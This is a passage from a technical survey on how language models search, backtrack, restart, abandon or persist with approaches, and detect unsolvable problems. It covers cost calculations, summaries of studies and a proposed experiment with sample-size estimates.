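They trained small models from scratch on Countdown with four numbers and on hard 9-by-9 Sudokus that start with about 20 digits. The backtracking models learned from records of depth-first searches, and the direct models learned from only the solution paths in those records. In the tests, a backtracking model wrote one search of up to 4,096 tokens, while a direct model wrote many separate solutions and got credit if any was correct.

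Each new token takes more computation as a text gets longer, because the model has to relate it to all the earlier ones. By the researchers' formula, one search of 4,096 tokens takes the Countdown model roughly 45% more computation than 32 attempts of 128 tokens each, even though both use the same number of tokens.

At every budget, the direct model solved more Countdown puzzles, while the backtracking model solved more Sudoku puzzles. Qin and colleagues offer three reasons for the difference.

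One is that the backtracking model imitates a particular search, including its faults. The program that wrote the Countdown searches solved only 57% of the puzzles, because it sometimes discarded the branch that contained the solution. The model tended to make the most mistakes on the same puzzles as the program, and the model solved 51% with its full budget. Larger versions, up to 144 million parameters, did no better, while larger direct models kept improving. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped, but not enough to beat the direct model. The Sudoku program solved about 98% of its puzzles, so the Sudoku model learned from much better searches.

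Another reason is that the search records spell out every step, including some that a model could work out without writing them down. A version trained on records that skip one intermediate step solved 62% of the Countdown puzzles, close to the direct model's result.

The third reason is depth. A Countdown solution takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. To make Countdown deeper, the researchers joined two puzzles, so that the first four of eight numbers had to make the fifth and the last four then had to make the target. This shrank the direct model's lead, and in some cases the backtracking model came out ahead. Making Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells of each puzzle narrowed the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters, though the results at 17 million were unclear. But the joined Countdown puzzle also lets the model check its work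 halfway through, so backtracking may have gained from easier dead-end detection as well as from depth.

The researchers then trained both Countdown models further with GRPO, on puzzles the models had already seen. The backtracking model's accuracy rose from 51% to nearly 70%, well above that of the program it had learned from, and it no longer made the same pattern of mistakes as the program. The direct model's first-attempt accuracy rose to about 42%, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones added little. Even so, the direct model had already done as well before GRPO as the backtracking model did after it, when the direct model was allowed many attempts at each puzzle.

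The direct model's success on Countdown also depends on a program that checks every attempt. When Qin and colleagues instead picked the most common answer from many attempts, the model did hardly better than with a single attempt.

### What an error costs

Depth matters because an attempt succeeds only if every step is correct. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with only one correct choice, and the model picks it 80% of the time. If the model always writes all ten steps, checks the result and starts again after a failure, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. It needs 9.3 attempts on average, which is about 93 steps.

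Consider a model that has an 80% chance of getting each step right on any try, working on a solution with 10 steps. If it notices each wrong step immediately and replaces only that step, it needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 tries per step, or 12.5 in all, of which 2.5 are errors. If it takes five more steps after each error before returning to where it went wrong, the total is 12.5 + 2.5 × 5 = 25.

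| Steps in the solution | Full restarts | Backtracking, errors noticed at once | Backtracking, five extra steps per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 93 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 30 | about 24,000 | 37.5 | 75 |

At three steps, the depth of Countdown, full restarts are cheaper than backtracking with slow detection. At thirty, they are hopeless.

Noticing errors early helps even without backtracking. A model that starts over from the beginning as soon as it makes a wrong step solves the ten-step problem in about 42 steps. Nearly two thirds of the reduction from 93 steps to 12.5 therefore comes from stopping early, and the rest from keeping the correct steps.

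False rejections can be much more damaging. If the model wrongly rejects a correct step 10% of the time and never returns to it, it succeeds only 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%, however long it runs. If it can retry rejected steps, the same error rate raises the average number of steps only from 12.5 to 13.9.

This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues, who found that Qwen3-8B seldom returned to a workable branch after ruling it out, yet was not clearly more likely to answer wrongly when it had ruled one out. A possible explanation is that many puzzles have several solutions. If every step had two correct choices, and the model had an independent 10% chance of rejecting each, the 35% would rise to about 90%.

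The calculation assumes that the final check is perfect, that every step takes the same amount of compute, that the model always finds the right return point, and that its chance of choosing correctly stays at 80% after a failure. The last assumption is the least realistic, because a model that has just made a mistake is often prone to repeating it, which increases the compute needed for both restarting and backtracking.

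### Why early detection matters

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) replaces the fixed 80% with a model that learns from its failed attempts. The model writes a solution, marks a step as wrong, and tries again with all earlier attempts still in its context. Each time it marks a step as wrong, the probability of that step falls by a fixed factor. The model needs to find the step into a dead end, meaning the first step after which no correct solution is possible.

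If the model has at least some fixed chance of finding that step, the number of attempts it needs grows roughly in proportion to

n × W × log(1/γ) ÷ (p × η)

where n is the number of steps in a solution, W the number of possible next steps, γ the smallest chance the original model gives to continuing correctly, p the chance of blaming the right step, and η the strength of the correction. The full bound has two more terms, for how often the model must see an error before it can recognise it and for how certain success has to be. Doubling the length of the solution roughly doubles the number of attempts. With independent attempts and an 80% chance per step, every ten extra steps multiply the number by 9.3.

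The model does not have to be good at finding the error. If p is 10%, the search takes longer but is still practical. Late detection is far worse, because a model that locates errors only in the second half of its solutions may fail 2^(n/2) times before its first step improves, or about a million times for a 40-step solution.

Shorter delays also add a lot of search. If the model detects an error up to D steps late, the bound grows by a factor of 1 + W + W² + … + W^D. With three choices per step, this is 13 for a delay of two steps and 364 for a delay of five. The model has to rule out the continuations of the bad step before it identifies that step as the error. In the earlier calculation, a five-step delay added little search only because the model then went straight back to the error.

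False rejections do limited harm in this theory because blaming a correct step makes the model less likely to choose it but doesn't rule it out. If the model wrongly blames each correct step at most d times, the number of attempts grows at most in proportion to d.

The theory assumes that the model never resumes from a branch it has already rejected, but real models often do. Wolf and colleagues found such loops in 48% of failed attempts at the 2025 AIME problems by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 28% of those by the 14B version, both released in 2025. When the models always chose the most probable token, the figures rose to 83% and 44%.

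There is also little evidence that models can identify early enough which step to backtrack to. Qwen3-4B could often locate the first error in a chain of arithmetic, but that error was a planted miscalculation, which is easier to find than a step into a dead end.

### Permission to undo moves

A model that can backtrack may also not do it well. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Spatial-Gym, a set of grid puzzles in which the player draws a path from a start to an end. The path may not cross itself and must satisfy rules such as passing through certain dots or separating stones of different colours. The model chooses one move at a time from a list of legal moves, and in one version it can also undo moves.

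Without permission to undo, the best of eight open models, GPT-OSS 120B from 2025, solved 16.0% of 500 puzzles, compared with 98.0% for people. Allowing undoing raised the scores of weaker models such as Magistral Small and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points, or at most about 14 puzzles. Among the stronger models, GPT-OSS 120B scored 5.8 points lower when allowed to undo, and OLMo 3.1 32B scored 1.8 points lower.

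The stronger models rarely used the option. GPT-OSS typically took about 1.2 steps for every step in its final path, while Magistral Small took about 2.2. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that training rewards confident answers and discourages models from revising them, but they did not test this.

Undoing helped models escape when they had run out of legal moves. R1-Distill reached the end of the path in 88% of puzzles, up from 50%, and GPT-OSS in 94%, up from 85%. But a path that reaches the end can still break a rule, and the puzzle finishes at that point, so the model can no longer undo anything. The models seem to have backtracked when they had no legal moves left, but missed dead ends where they could still move.

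They also drew shorter paths when they could undo moves. A program that always takes the shortest path, ignoring the rules, solves 6.4% of the puzzles. Moving towards that strategy would help models that score below 6.4% and hurt those above it, since harder puzzles often need a detour. Kaesberg and colleagues' explanation fits the pattern well, though memorised solutions in the original format could also have contributed to the losses.

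### Switching too soon

*Underthinking* means abandoning a promising approach before following it far enough. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) introduced the term after finding that reasoning models such as QwQ-32B-Preview changed approach more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. Guo and colleagues quote that paper as finding 418% more switches and 225% more tokens in wrong answers. That is about 1.6 times as many switches per token, so length explains only part of the difference. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that underthinking becomes more frequent as problems get harder.

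Frequent switching may mean that the model is stuck, so these comparisons cannot show that it abandoned anything useful. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the abandoned approaches directly. They cut a response wherever the model changed direction, gave the model the problem and one abandoned approach, and had it continue while blocking words such as "wait" and "however". If it reached the right answer, they counted the approach as promising. They then trained the model to prefer that continuation to the switch it had made.

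In four models from 2025 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this training cut average token use by 19% to 35% and raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points. The models also improved at programming, although all the training problems were mathematical.

The researchers chose this selective method because blocking every switch would also trap a model in bad approaches. But they discarded the approaches that failed, so their training data contains no cases where switching was the better choice. Training on this data could also teach a model to persist in dead ends, and their accuracy figures do not separate that effect from persistence in good approaches. Adding continuations from known dead ends, with switching as the preferred response, would address this.

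### Carrying on too long

The opposite error, *overthinking*, is to continue reasoning when it no longer helps. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured it in six open models by cutting off each chain of thought at many places and having the model answer 16 times from each. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first reached its maximum, and final accuracy was 9.03 points below that maximum.

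Both figures probably exaggerate how much a model could gain by stopping earlier. The maximum accuracy is the best of many noisy measurements, so some of the drop from it is due to chance. If a model would answer wrongly at every point, its accuracy is at its maximum of zero from the start, so all its thinking counts as coming after the maximum, even though failing to solve a hard problem doesn't necessarily mean the model thought too much.

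*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. However, that point can be identified only in hindsight, because the answer could still change. In *VERS* (2026), researchers waited until a model had given the same answer at four checks in a row, typically after about 540 tokens, and then either stopped it or let it continue. Stopping lowered accuracy, so some of the reasoning that seemed redundant was correcting wrong answers.

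The timing of backtracking may be a better signal. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at AIME problems. On the 2024 problems, the first clear reconsideration typically came after about 2,000 words in correct attempts and 3,000 in wrong ones. In the last twentieth of an attempt, the model was reconsidering in 4% to 5% of segments when it was right and 21% to 25% when it was wrong. Early, isolated corrections are therefore compatible with success, but clusters of late ones are a bad sign. The comparison pools easy and hard problems, so problem difficulty may explain some of the difference.

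A model can also continue for a long time without questioning the mistake behind its wrong answer. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu et al., 2026) examined 484 wrong answers from four open models and found that in 89% of them the model had committed early to something wrong and never revised it. GPT-OSS-20B reached the right answer 17.5% of the time when it went back to the wrong commitment, compared with 6.7% when it continued from a later point where it was already questioning its work. Keeping the mistake in the context seems to make it harder for the model to correct.

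They also trained a small model to predict where an attempt had gone wrong and restart it from just before that point. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 64.5% to 69.1% for an 8B model but fell from 80.6% to 79.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. A strong model's attempts are more often nearly right, so restarting from the wrong point discards more good work.

A single test of one error can be misleading, because a model that switches less may simply overthink more. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) therefore measures both.

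### Choosing what to do next

**Backtracking** is the best choice when a solution has many steps, errors show up soon after they happen, and the model can identify which earlier steps are still good. Hard Sudokus fit this description better than Countdown. The advantage disappears if the model takes a long time to detect an error or keeps repeating it.

**Restarting** makes sense when the mistake came early, or when the model detects an error but can't locate it. Re², which trains a model to restart, suits the second case because it doesn't require a return point. Restarting is wasteful when the attempt already contains a good idea that needs more work.

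Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, make this last condition precise by separating finding a workable strategy from carrying it out. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a strategy in each block of computation, and a 50% chance of completing the proof in the block where it finds one. If a second block always completes a proof whose strategy was found in the first, continuing every failed attempt adds 9.5 percentage points to the success rate, while restarting adds 4.75. If a second block never completes such a proof, continuing adds only 4.5 points, slightly less than restarting.

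The experiment used 57 Olympiad problems and blocks of 200,000 tokens. The models received a short sketch of a correct strategy, so that execution could be measured separately from finding a strategy. GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs within the first block, which left little room for improvement with more time. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 in the first block and 153 after eight, and it did slightly better by always continuing than by always restarting.

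For Muse Spark 1.2, restarting was much better than continuing. Always continuing led to an average of 9.7 fewer solved attempts at each decision point than making the better choice for each problem, while always restarting led to 0.6 fewer. In 38 of its 171 attempts without a sketch, Muse had stopped because it found no gap in its work, although it had never produced a valid proof, and continuing such an attempt achieves nothing. The differences for the other three models were small enough that chance could explain them.

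**Parallel attempts** are best for short problems with a reliable check that takes little compute, provided that the attempts differ. Training that makes the attempts more alike, as GRPO did with Qin's direct model, removes much of the benefit. Parallel attempts also finish sooner than the same number of restarts in sequence. Without a check, a developer needs another way to choose among the answers.

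Giving up becomes reasonable when another attempt is too unlikely to succeed to justify the compute. Suppose a model can solve half of the problems it receives, and each independent attempt at one of those succeeds 20% of the time. After ten failed attempts at a problem, the chance that the model can solve it falls from 50% to about 10%, and the next attempt has about a 2% chance of success. A model that stops there should report only that it found no solution.

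## Testing whether a model has learned to detect dead ends

After training, a model can score better on unsolvable problems without getting any better at detecting dead ends. Evaluators need separate tests for whether it has just learned to recognize what a generator's unsolvable puzzles look like, to refuse more often, or to write "wait, this isn't working" more often.

### Surface features of generated puzzles

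Each unsolvable maze in UnsolvableQA has one more wall than the solvable maze it came from. A model might use regularities like this to identify unsolvable mazes without searching them. Peng and colleagues used fixed templates for the training prompts and more varied wording for the test prompts. This guards against a model relying on cues in the wording, but it could still rely on cues in the puzzles, such as the extra wall.

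A better test uses matched pairs of puzzles that differ in one constraint but otherwise look alike. For mazes, a program can add one wall to each of two copies, blocking every route in one and leaving a route open in the other. In the Game of 24, the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 8 have a solution, (1 + 1 + 1) × 8, while 1, 1, 1 and 7 can make at most 21. The model gets credit for a pair only if it solves the solvable puzzle and rejects the other. If it judges by features that the two puzzles share, it gives both the same verdict and scores zero. If it rejects puzzles at random with probability q, it gets both verdicts right in q × (1 − q) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

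A simple statistical classifier is a useful baseline. If it can predict which puzzles are unsolvable from the number of walls or the size of the numbers, a language model has to beat it before the model's detection rate is much evidence that it has learned to detect dead ends.

Changing the obstacle also helps. A model trained on graphs with bottlenecks could be tested on graphs whose points form two groups of unequal size, with edges only between the groups. A round trip has to alternate between the groups, so it can't visit every point exactly once, even if the graph has no bottleneck.

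The unanswerable questions in *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, are problems that reviewers rejected from the main benchmark because of a logical flaw or a missing assumption, rather than problems with generated flaws. A refusal earns credit only if it addresses whether the question makes mathematical sense.

### Refusing more often

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the rate of false rejections on comparable solvable problems. *ReliableMath* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model from 2024, on solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems. Some of the training responses were refusals to answer. Before this training, the model never said it didn't know. Afterwards it did so on 9.56% of unsolvable problems and 9.58% of solvable ones, so these refusals carried no information about whether a solution existed.

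The model also learned to call problems unsolvable, and its detection rate rose from 1.4% to 22.7%. On solvable problems, it gave the right answer 48.9% of the time and declined 9.6% of the time. The remaining 41.5% could include problems it wrongly called unsolvable as well as wrong answers.

In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) found a similar pattern in two versions of Llama, one adapted to French and the other to Greek. When the prompt allowed the models to decline problems, each declined more unsolvable problems in the language it was adapted to than in English, but it also declined more solvable ones.

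One way to separate a model's ability to recognise unsolvable puzzles from its willingness to refuse is to ask it how likely each puzzle is to be unsolvable. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen unsolvable puzzle gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen solvable one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. If the model's probabilities all rise by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change because the ranking stays the same.

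False rejections matter even more outside a benchmark, where unsolvable problems may be rare. Suppose a model detects 87.5% of unsolvable problems and wrongly rejects 10% of solvable ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, about 90% of its rejections are right. If only 1% of the problems are unsolvable, about 8% of its rejections are right.

### Doubt without a change of course

A model can express doubt without changing what it does. In one trace from Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B tries to make 24 from 1, 2, 7 and 10, which can be done with 7 × 2 + 10 × 1. It writes "Let me think", "Not sure" and "Wait, maybe using subtraction", but none of these steps leads to a new state.

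Such phrases can also change a model's behaviour even when they have little to do with its chances of solving the problem. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence expressing doubt or confidence into a model's reasoning, then let the model answer by itself or hand the problem to a tool. Across 18 combinations of open models and tasks, the median difference in how often the model used the tool was 20.6 percentage points. The problems on which its choice changed were only weakly related to those it could not solve alone.

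A solver can help test whether doubt reflects a detected dead end by labeling each state where the model expresses doubt as solvable or a dead end. If the model expresses doubt at 60% of dead ends and 55% of solvable states equally deep in the search, most of the doubt is habit. Evaluators can then check whether the model returns to a solvable state, takes a step it has not already tried, and solves the puzzle. Pyligent grades the choice of return point, but success after the return shows whether going back was useful. If fresh attempts with the same number of tokens succeed just as often, the model gained nothing by keeping its earlier steps.

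### What tests of flawed questions show

The Unreasonable Math Problems benchmark pairs existing problems with flawed versions of them. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, made 1,129 flawed versions, kept only those whose wording stayed close to the original, and checked them by hand. In one example, a man with a salary of $6,000 spends two thirds of it on rent, donates three quarters of the rest, and gives his daughter $700, which would leave him with −$200.

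Nineteen models were tested on both versions. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer to a flawed problem as 1 if it identified and explained the flaw, 0.5 if it did so partly, and 0 if it missed the flaw.

| Model | Originals solved | Average score on flawed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (2024) | 89.4% | 0.267 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 86.3% | 0.607 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 95.9% | 0.815 |
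| Grok-3-Reasoning (2025) | 94.2% | 0.891 |

The reasoning models in the table noticed more flaws without rejecting every problem. DeepSeek-R1 solved 95.9% of the originals, so it can't have falsely rejected more than 4.1% of them. Ma and colleagues also scored models on only the flawed problems whose originals they could solve. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.824 on these, almost the same as its overall score, so weak mathematical ability does not explain most of the flaws it missed.

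However, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often responded to flawed problems with long answers that never reached a conclusion. They used phrases such as "rethink" much more often than on the original problems, and their text became more repetitive. On the salary problem, one reasoning model kept correcting itself for more than 14,000 tokens.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that reasoning models notice more flaws. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Two models with added reasoning training, s1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often gave a definite answer even after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. Letting them reason longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally worse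 at abstaining.

The type of flaw may explain part of the difference. About 67% of the Unreasonable Math Problems contain an incorrect assumption or inconsistent conditions, which a model can discover by working through the problem. Many AbstentionBench questions instead lack information, and a model that reasons for longer has more chances to invent it. ReliableMath contains both kinds of flaw, and models generally recognised contradictions more often than missing conditions. Contradictions are more like dead ends because they leave no possible answer, whereas a missing condition often leaves several.

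ReliableMath has 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants. With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the flaw in its reasoning for 59.8% of the unsolvable problems, as judged by GPT-5, but never called a problem unsolvable in its final answer. When the prompt allowed that answer, R1 gave it for 54.9% of the unsolvable problems, and its accuracy on solvable ones fell only from 74.8% to 73.5%. Allowing that answer did not help smaller models. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 57.5% of the solvable problems but identified only 0.3% of the unsolvable ones.

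Finding these flaws often takes little search. Experts judged that about 42% of the unsolvable variants had an obvious flaw. The detection rate of o3-mini, a 2025 model, hardly depended on how difficult the original problem was. If the model had needed to work through each problem to find the flaw, the rate would probably have fallen as the problems got harder.

Mazes test search more directly, and newer models do much better on them. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) showed models pictures of mazes, including a group of 14 with no path to the goal. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, recognised 2 of the 14 as unsolvable without reasoning and all 14 with a low reasoning budget. On the 100 main mazes, its accuracy at judging whether a path existed was 99% with reasoning and 74% without. A model that always claimed there was a path would score close to 74%.

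GPT-5.5 therefore had a high detection rate and almost no false rejections. But the models that did well typically turned the picture into a text grid and searched it step by step, which is different from recognising a dead end early. GPT-5.5 solved only 4 of 10 solvable 20-by-20 mazes, where this method takes many more tokens. Reading the picture was another obstacle. Claude Opus 4.7, also from April 2026, solved 31% of the mazes from pictures and 90% from text grids, so a test of dead-end detection should present the puzzle in a form the model can read.

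### Signals inside the model

DeepSeek-R1 often identified a flaw in its reasoning and then gave an answer anyway. Models may also detect that a problem has no solution without writing this in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in five open reasoning models from 2025, using the rewritten mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. For most of the models, a simple classifier trained on the internal activations could tell answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

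They also interrupted models that had failed to abstain and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, there was at least one point where the model would correctly decline to answer. Some of these refusals could be chance, since they interrupted each attempt many times. They therefore asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable. The explanations were often correct, but the request tells the models that the question is flawed. Making the same request about answerable questions would show how often models invent a flaw.

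Liu and colleagues monitored the internal signal during reasoning and prompted the model to abstain when the signal was strong. With this intervention, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 60.9% of unanswerable problems, up from 16.9%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%.

A classifier can, however, rely on the same surface features as a language model. Xiros and colleagues could predict whether a problem was solvable from the earliest part of a model's reasoning, but the prediction did not improve much as the reasoning continued. That looks more like a reaction to the problem's wording than the result of a search, because the prediction should improve as a search rules out possibilities.

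In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) used a model's activations before it started writing to predict whether it would solve a problem. To remove surface cues, they balanced the topics and matched the lengths of 423 problems the model had solved and 423 it had not. The predictions were 70% to 75% accurate for three models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. But a problem that is too hard for the model can still have a solution, so a prediction of failure does not show that the problem is a dead end.

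The study closest to dead-end detection, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026), trained a model with only 3 million parameters to write out searches for a six-number form of Countdown, including explicit returns to earlier states. A program labelled every state by whether the target was still reachable. Classifiers could recover much of this information from the model's activations.

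The classifier's accuracy may also have simpler explanations. Backtracking usually restores a solvable state, so the classifier can get those cases right just by recognising that the model has backtracked. How many numbers remain and how far they are from the target also help predict whether a state is a dead end, so the classifier should be more accurate than a prediction based on these visible features. It should also work on states where the model makes the wrong choice, since Ye and colleagues' classifier was much less reliable on the model's actual mistakes than overall.

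Even a real signal may not control what the model does. Nwadike and colleagues shifted activations in the directions associated with correct reasoning, but no direction consistently improved the results. Sanyal and colleagues also found that such shifts left the final solutions unchanged. Xiros and colleagues got Qwen3-4B to abstain more often, but applying the shift throughout a response raised false abstentions from about 1% to between 60% and 80%. Applying it only where the classifier predicted an unsolvable problem avoided most of these false abstentions. In Gemma 4 31B and Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the activations had no effect on abstention. So far, using the signal to trigger an outside program has worked better than using it to change the model's reasoning directly.

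A latent reasoning model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly instead of writing a chain of thought. Researchers can read off its preferred answer after each pass, which makes changes in that answer easier to follow. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) tested Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025, on 260 multiple-choice questions. When they replaced the correct option with another wrong one, the model stayed undecided through all 30 passes.

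When the correct option was present, the model switched from one leading answer to another in 32% of cases, and it was 34% more accurate in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of the switches, it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

A model can be undecided without recognising that no option is correct. This model might be just as undecided on a hard question with a correct option, and it had no way to answer "none of these". Cui and Ye compared the altered questions with the originals and with easier versions, but comparing them with equally hard questions that have a correct option would be more informative.

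Researchers could combine a classifier of this kind with a solver to find out whether a model registers a dead end without acting on it. They would check whether the classifier had already identified the dead ends where the model kept going. If it usually had, the model needs to learn to act on what it registers; otherwise, it needs to learn to recognise dead ends.

### The missing experiment

None of these tests shows whether practice with dead ends helps a model solve new problems that have solutions. An experiment could test this by training copies of one model in four ways, each using the same 4,000 solvable puzzles plus 2,000 others.

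| Training data | The 2,000 added puzzles |
|---|---|
| Solvable only | More solvable puzzles |
| Unsolvable problems | Unsolvable puzzles, each matched to a solvable one |
| Failed branches | Solvable puzzles with the opening steps already written, half of them leading to a dead end |
| Workable openings | Solvable puzzles with the opening steps already written, none leading to a dead end |

Every copy gets the same number of training steps, the same instructions and the same rewards. The penalty for false rejections must also be the same, because in UnsolvableRL's ablation it seemed to affect accuracy more than the unsolvable data did. When the opening steps are already written, the model is trained only on what it writes after them. The workable openings separate the effect of practising with dead ends from the effect of continuing someone else's work.

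The solvable-only copy gets 50% more practice on complete solvable puzzles than the others. A fifth copy, trained on just the shared 4,000 puzzles for two thirds as many steps, would show how much that extra practice helps. Under GRPO, copies trained for the same number of steps may still not learn the same amount, so the researchers should record, for each kind of data, how often all attempts at a problem earn the same reward. They should also record how many tokens each copy generates.

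The main test should measure accuracy only on solvable puzzles of kinds absent from the training, such as Sokoban, graph colouring and logic grids, all with the same token limit. Matched pairs and solver labels can help determine whether any gain comes from better detection. If the copy trained on failed branches beats the one trained on workable openings, and most of its advantage comes from puzzles where it entered a dead end and got out, the training has probably taught backtracking.

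Such a gain may be small, so the test has to be large. Suppose one copy solves 60% of the puzzles and another 63%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of puzzles needed for each copy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.37) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,100

This assumes independent samples, as if each copy attempted each puzzle in its own separate set once. With the 458 solvable test problems in UnsolvableQA, the chance of detecting a 3-point difference is only about 15%, and the difference would have to be about 9 points to give an 80% chance.

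Giving both copies the same puzzles reduces the number needed. Puzzles that both solve or both fail do not affect the difference between them, so only those that exactly one of them solves matter. If these make up a share s of the puzzles and the difference in accuracy is d, the number needed is approximately

n = 7.85 × s ÷ d²

| Puzzles that only one copy solves | Puzzles needed to detect 3 points |
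|---|---|
| 47% | 4,100 |
| 30% | 2,600 |
| 20% | 1,700 |
| 10% | 870 |

The 47% in the top row is the expected figure if the two copies' successes are unrelated, and pairing then saves nothing. Copies of the same model should agree more often than they would by chance, and a small pilot can measure how much more often. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also used pairing to compare languages, repeatedly resampling the same problems in each.

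If the copies disagree on 20% of puzzles, 1,700 puzzles are enough for one comparison. The two main comparisons are unsolvable problems against solvable problems only, and failed branches against workable openings. Testing each at the 2.5% level raises the number to about 2,100 puzzles, or 300 of each of seven kinds. The results should also be broken down by kind, since a gain on only one would be weak evidence of a general skill.

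Making several attempts at each puzzle also helps, but only by reducing the effect of luck in individual attempts. If luck accounts for half of the variation in the 20% case, four attempts per puzzle lower the number of puzzles needed for one comparison from about 1,700 to 1,100. Even unlimited attempts would not lower it below about 870.

Two training runs on the same data can produce models of different accuracy, and testing on more puzzles doesn't reduce that variation. Most comparisons in this field use one run per method. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 3-point difference takes about five runs of each method, even with unlimited test puzzles. Comparing the four main kinds of training data would therefore take about 20 runs.
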